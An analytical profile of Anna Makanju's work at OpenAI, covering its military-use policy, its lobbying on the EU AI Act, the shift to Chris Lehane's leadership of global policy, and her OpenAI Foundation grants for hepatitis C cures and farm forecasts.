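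Makanju's explanation is believable but incomplete. Protecting open-source software has clear civilian value, and a ban on all military use could easily block it. But OpenAI could have kept the ban and made an exception for cybersecurity or healthcare. Instead, it removed the reference to the military altogether, which also left room for intelligence analysis, logistics and other work her examples did not cover. Her years at the Pentagon made her well suited to defend the company's decision, but the interview does not establish whether she had recommended it.

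### Constructive partner or regulatory capture

People who dealt with Makanju in Washington generally spoke well of her. A former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that she was "a straight shooter" who "genuinely cared about AI safety". A former Obama administration official, now working on AI policy, said she was trying to help OpenAI get an audience and "be seen as a constructive player".

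Both officials spoke anonymously for an article that contrasted her with the more combative Lehane, which probably helped her. The second comment is also less of a compliment than it first appears, because it describes what she was trying to achieve for OpenAI, and a critic of the company could have said the same.

Sarah West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, thought the "chummy" hearing showed how effective private events like Altman's dinner had been. She also argued that technology executives encouraged the idea that AI was too difficult for Congress to understand, which shifted responsibility from elected officials to the industry. Company briefings are open to that objection even if they are accurate.

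The larger worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Under a licensing system, for example, an established company can afford the lawyers, tests and paperwork, but a new competitor may not be able to, and the agency may come to rely on the established company for technical advice. Axios reported in 2026 that critics still saw support for regulation as favouring the leading laboratories.

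Altman's 2023 plan partly addressed this concern because it would have applied only above a capability threshold. Small developers could have stayed below it, and OpenAI would have been among the first companies to need a licence. But the threshold's effect would have depended on where the government set it, and OpenAI would certainly have wanted a say in that. Congress had not enacted such a regime when Altman argued against mandatory vetting in 2025, so no one could observe whom it would have helped.

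OpenAI also spent $5.01 million on conventional lobbying in Washington from 2023 to 2025, including $590,000 paid to the law firm DLA Piper, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group. The total includes more than a year of spending after Makanju was replaced. Spending figures do not reveal what OpenAI asked for, but some of its requests in Europe are public.

### Lobbying on the EU AI Act

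Perrigo obtained the European Commission's records through freedom of information requests. Three OpenAI employees first met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. They worried that the AI Act would treat general-purpose systems as "high-risk", a category with strict requirements for transparency, traceability and human oversight. A Commission source recalled that the employees did not say what kind of regulation they wanted instead.

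OpenAI answered that question in September with a seven-page white paper. The company wrote that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It described its own safety measures at length and made several requests. The version of the law that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 was closer to OpenAI's position than the earlier text.

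| What OpenAI requested in September 2022 | The Parliament's text of June 2023 |
|---|---|
| No automatic high-risk status for general-purpose systems | No such status; a separate category of "foundation models" with fewer duties |
| Removal of an amendment making systems high-risk if their text or images could pass for human work | Amendment absent |
| Exceptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | Exemption for systems that only assist human decisions or have no material effect on them |
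| Freedom to make quick safety updates without a long official assessment first | Outcome not reported by Perrigo |

Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, said, "They got what they asked for." Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but resisted lawmakers' proposals to make such measures a legal minimum. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that European policymakers had requested the company's comments, that the draft had since changed substantially, and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

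The sequence of events does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes. Microsoft and Google had lobbied for a similar approach, which would place the strictest duties on companies that put AI to high-risk uses rather than on those that build general-purpose models. France and Germany also worried about heavy regulation of such models, partly because they wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, according to Fortune (2023).

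The Parliament's text also required developers of large models to assess risks, prevent illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material. The provisional deal of December 2023 added cybersecurity controls and reporting on system architecture for the most powerful models. OpenAI had supported the separate category for foundation models, so it accepted some binding duties while resisting heavier ones.

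The lobbying therefore supports part of the capture argument. OpenAI sought lighter obligations for itself, and its preferred division of duties would have moved some of the cost to its customers, many of them smaller companies. But other developers of general-purpose models stood to benefit from the same changes, so the lobbying does not support the idea that OpenAI was trying to keep out rivals.

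It also makes Altman's public appeals look less generous. His licensing plan was an early suggestion to a Congress with no bill before it, while the European draft would have imposed real costs on products OpenAI was already selling. Still, a company can consistently want licences for future, more powerful models and oppose a high-risk label for GPT-3.

Makanju was in charge of public policy when OpenAI sent the white paper, so it very probably fell within her responsibilities. Perrigo does not mention her or identify the employees who went to Brussels, and it is unknown how far she shaped the company's requests.

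## From global affairs to global impact and the OpenAI Foundation, 2024–2026

### Chris Lehane takes over global policy

Makanju led OpenAI's policy work for three years, until Chris Lehane took over in August 2024. Lehane had worked in the Clinton White House, run policy and communications at Airbnb, and set up Fairshake, a political fund that opposed critics of cryptocurrency in the 2024 elections. He began consulting for OpenAI around spring 2023. When the board dismissed Altman that November, Lehane helped him return as chief executive within days.

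OpenAI hired Lehane in early 2024 as vice president of public works, a role that did not obviously overlap with Makanju's. He told Axios in April (*OpenAI's Chris Lehane says AI is "critical infrastructure"*) that he would work with people beyond elected officials, in areas such as education, health care and science. Makanju still led the work with policymakers, and the two were to cooperate closely. When she told Axios "It's very tightly collaborative," she was describing the company after the November crisis, which OpenAI's executives believed had brought it closer together, and not Lehane in particular.

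This arrangement lasted about four months. On 30 August the New York Times reported that Lehane had become vice president of global policy, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Names Political Veteran Chris Lehane As Head Of Global Policy* (2024). TechStory reported that OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said the company was restructuring its global affairs team for a new phase of growth. Makanju became vice president of global impact, charged with making OpenAI's technology accessible worldwide.

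But a former OpenAI employee told Lapowsky, who was writing for the AI news site Transformer, that Makanju's move was involuntary and put her in a less prominent role. OpenAI declined to comment on personnel.

Only this anonymous person, who was also critical of Lehane, has said publicly that the move was involuntary. Makanju's remark in April does not contradict that claim, because she was speaking for the company and may not have known what was coming. It is easier to accept that the new role was less prominent, because Lehane now led OpenAI's work on legislation just as lawmakers were writing serious AI bills. Makanju's broad remit gave her less reason to appear beside Altman at a hearing.

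The best-known of those bills was California's SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some longtime staff thought the bill fairly mild and signed an open letter supporting it. OpenAI says it opposed SB 1047 before Lehane officially took the policy role. If so, the opposition began while Makanju still led global affairs, so Lehane replacing her cannot be the reason for it. Her own view of the bill is not public.

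The company's methods changed more clearly. Makanju had relied on briefings and demonstrations. In August 2025, Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), launched with input from Lehane and money from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It first targeted Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of an AI safety bill in New York. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, reported that Brockman backed away from his promised donations after a public backlash.

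By September 2026, Lehane was encouraging large states to adopt similar rules that would amount to a national standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026).

### Vice president of global impact

The global impact role matched an interest Makanju already had, whether or not she wanted to give up policy. In the April 2024 interview, she said that 92% of Fortune 500 companies used OpenAI's tools and asked how every charity or government agency serving disadvantaged people could use them too.

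Few projects from this period are linked to her by name. One is FarmerChat, an advice app for small farmers made by the nonprofit Digital Green. Its developers adapted GPT-4o Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller and cheaper models, to keep running costs low. In Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (February 2026), Makanju said the app made it easier and cheaper for agricultural advisers in India to give farmers timely information on where to plant crops and how to protect them from drought and disease. The app illustrates one form of "broad access", in which OpenAI supplies the model and an organization that farmers already know turns it into a service. Her part in arranging the partnership is unclear.

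That page calls her vice president of global affairs, a year and a half after she left the post. Her interview on the podcast I've Got Questions with Sinead Bovell, released on 30 October 2025, also uses the old title. Stanford's 2025 profile and the Foundation's 2026 announcement both call her vice president of global impact, so she had not returned to her former job. Digital Green may have reused an older quotation, and the podcast may have reused an older biography. The mistakes suggest that her new title was not well known outside OpenAI.

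Her public statements in 2025 were mostly about who would benefit from AI. She told Stanford Law School that she was thinking about how to create "an infrastructure that ensures a really broad benefit of this technology". The podcast's description repeats her point that the benefits will not come by default and adds that whole countries could be left behind. Her argument also suited OpenAI commercially, because wider access would bring it more users. That does not make the argument wrong, but a clinic or a farm office needs much more than access to a chatbot.

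Makanju expected AI to change legal work dramatically, especially in entry-level positions. She thought most jobs would involve working with AI tools, and that law students needed to learn to use them to extend their own expertise instead of just handing work over. This is useful advice for someone who gets a job, but it doesn't help a graduate whose entry-level position has disappeared. The podcast had chapters on retraining and on "a new social safety net", so she evidently discussed that problem, but the chapter titles don't show what she would do about it.

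### The move to the Foundation

On 24 March 2026, Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) that Makanju would join the Foundation in mid-April as head of AI for civil society and philanthropy. "Civil society" here means charities, community groups, universities and similar organizations outside government and business. Taylor wrote that Makanju would help these organizations use AI to speed up and expand their work.

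OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and created a for-profit business in 2019. According to *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), an agreement with regulators in October 2025 made it easier for the business to raise money from investors but left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also received shares that OpenAI valued at $130 billion. Makanju works on the foundation's grants, not on its oversight of the company.

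Taylor also pledged that the Foundation would spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience (preparing society for the risks of advanced AI) and community programmes. This was far more than the $7.6 million the nonprofit had given out in 2024, but less than 1% of the value of the Foundation's shares.

US law generally requires a private foundation to give away about 5% of its investment assets each year, which would be roughly $6.5 billion on a holding of that size. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the rule does not apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it still qualifies as a public charity. The comparison is a little unfair to a new organization with few staff and most of its wealth in shares of one company, but it gives a sense of how much more the Foundation could eventually spend.

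### Three priorities and a first grant

Makanju launched her programme on 13 August 2026. Makanju, in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, argued that organizations providing critical local services had usually been among the last to benefit from new technology, and set three priorities:

- using AI in essential services where it can improve access and results
- helping charities and community groups take up AI responsibly, with software, know-how and other assistance
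- creating common resources, so that other groups can copy what has worked for one of them

The first grant was $100 million to the Common Health Coalition, whose founders include the American Hospital Association, the American Medical Association and health insurers. The coalition is using it for an initiative called Breakthroughs to Follow-Through, which starts with hepatitis C. More than 2 million Americans have this liver infection, and about two-thirds of them remain untreated, although pills taken for 8 to 12 weeks cure more than 95% of patients.

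Makanju said the goal was to double cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts, with more places to follow. The Common Health Coalition aims to "at least double" the rates in eight states and localities within two years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Common Health Coalition secures $100M from OpenAI Foundation*. It planned to name the other four within six months.

Patients can drop out at several points. An antibody test shows whether someone has ever had the virus, and a second test, for the virus's genetic material (RNA), shows whether they still have it. Someone then has to tell the patient, a clinician has to prescribe the drugs, and an insurer often has to approve them. Another RNA test after treatment confirms the cure.

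The records of these steps may be spread across a laboratory, a clinic, an insurer and a state health department. Software could match them to find, for example, a man with a positive RNA test two years ago and no prescription since. It could then summarize his medical history and add him to a list for an outreach worker to call. Makanju wrote that the tools should direct limited staff to where they can do the most good, not replace the people who provide care.

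The money also pays for people to help states do this. EqualCure, a national hepatitis C treatment organization, leads a centre of expertise, and three other groups provide technical assistance, according to pharmaphorum's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $100m to boost hepatitis C cure rates*.

Experience elsewhere supports working through existing clinics and health departments. The Clinton Health Access Initiative's *CHAI HCV Lessons from a decade of progress* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 patients in public programmes in several countries. Its main lesson is that hepatitis C treatment expanded sustainably through routine health services, not separate projects. Countries also simplified the steps and let trained non-specialists treat patients. AI can help find patients, but treating them still depends on insurers covering the drugs and clinics having nurses.

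### How to tell whether it worked

Makanju did not define the rate in her launch text's phrase "doubling the cure rate." One possible measure is the share of people with a confirmed current infection who later cleared the virus, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has estimated. Roppolo (2026), in *HIV & HCV Surveillance Gaps*, cites a median of 29% across states, from 10% in West Virginia to 51% in Connecticut. The federal goals were 58% by 2025 and 80% by 2030.

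A typical state that doubled its rate would therefore reach 58%, the level the government had wanted by 2025. Connecticut could not double its rate, because the result would exceed 100%. A programme that includes strong performers may need a different measure, such as the number of people cured each year.

Roppolo describes other weaknesses in the CDC figures. They start with people who have been diagnosed, and they cannot distinguish people cured by drugs from people who cleared the virus naturally. In a CDC survey, only 26% of health departments received all negative RNA results, which show that a patient no longer has the virus. A state that used its grant to collect more of these results would see its measured clearance rate rise even if no more patients had been treated.

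Better screening could have the opposite effect. The liver specialist Norah Terrault says about a third of infected people in the United States still lack a diagnosis, and in *Closing the Gap From HCV Diagnosis to Cure* (2026) she also argues for expanding treatment in primary care. Diagnosing these people would be a success, but it would lower the rate at first by adding many untreated patients to the total. The coalition should therefore publish the numbers of people tested, diagnosed, treated and cured, along with the percentages.

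Insurance records would be a useful check. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Less Than 25 Percent of Medicaid Beneficiaries With Hepatitis C Received Treatment* (2026) reports how many patients in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, got the drugs within six months. Medicaid will also start collecting data for a hepatitis C quality measure in 2027. Evaluators could use these figures to compare the participating states with similar states outside the initiative. Without that comparison, they could easily credit AI with gains that came from new federal policy or from hiring more outreach workers.

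By early December 2026 the initiative was less than four months old, and no cure-rate results were public.

### Later grants

Within weeks, Makanju's team announced its second initiative, $60 million for weather and crop-disease forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* names six recipients, including the University of Chicago, which will help national weather agencies adapt AI models, and Digital Green, which will add the forecasts to FarmerChat. The goal is to reach 100 million farmers in South and Southeast Asia and East Africa over three years.

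That works out to 60 cents per farmer, which is plausible for a phone message but would not pay for much personal advice. The Foundation cites randomized trials in which timely forecasts changed what farmers planted and spent, which could raise their incomes. Counting the farmers who receive a forecast is much easier than counting those who earn more because of it, so the planned impact evaluations matter more than the headline target.

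On 14 October the OpenAI Foundation and the Rockefeller Foundation launched Cities Deliver, a $50 million initiative that offers nonprofits grants of $500,000 to $2 million to help city governments use AI. First-round proposals were due on 29 November, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Cities Deliver*. The initiative grew out of a 2023 meeting that Rockefeller organized with OpenAI, when Makanju was in charge of global affairs. Some projects that followed the meeting are already running, including a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro.

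The mid-October 2026 announcement quotes Makanju as the OpenAI Foundation's head of civil society and philanthropy, and no change in her role had been announced by early December.

### The Foundation's independence

Other nonprofits were worried about the Foundation before Makanju joined it. In January 2026, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reported concerns about its accountability and its close ties to a fast-growing company. The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* put the Foundation's stake at 26% and argued that the nonprofit had in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

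That argument equates ownership with control, although the 2025 agreement left the nonprofit's board in charge. But investors who own most of the shares expect a return, and the board has to deal with them. The value of the Foundation's shares also depends on the company's success.

The Foundation has not publicly answered these critics in detail. Its recruitment notice uses its standard description of itself as a separate nonprofit corporation that "operates independently" of the company. Although legally separate, the two still have close ties. Taylor's March announcement appeared on the company's website, and Makanju and Wojciech Zaremba, the head of AI resilience, both came from OpenAI.

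Makanju's programme has an obvious conflict of interest because she funds organizations to adopt AI while OpenAI sells it. Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software, reports in *A $100 Million Bet That the Discovery Was Never the Problem* (2026) that the health grants are not tied to one AI platform. The Foundation's separate fund for community groups, which gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October, lets recipients choose any tool or none, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

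These terms remove the most direct conflict of interest, because a charity does not have to buy from OpenAI to get a grant. OpenAI could still gain if more organizations start using AI and many of them pick the best-known supplier. The products grantees choose, and the reasons they give, would be better evidence of the programme's independence than the Foundation's description of itself.
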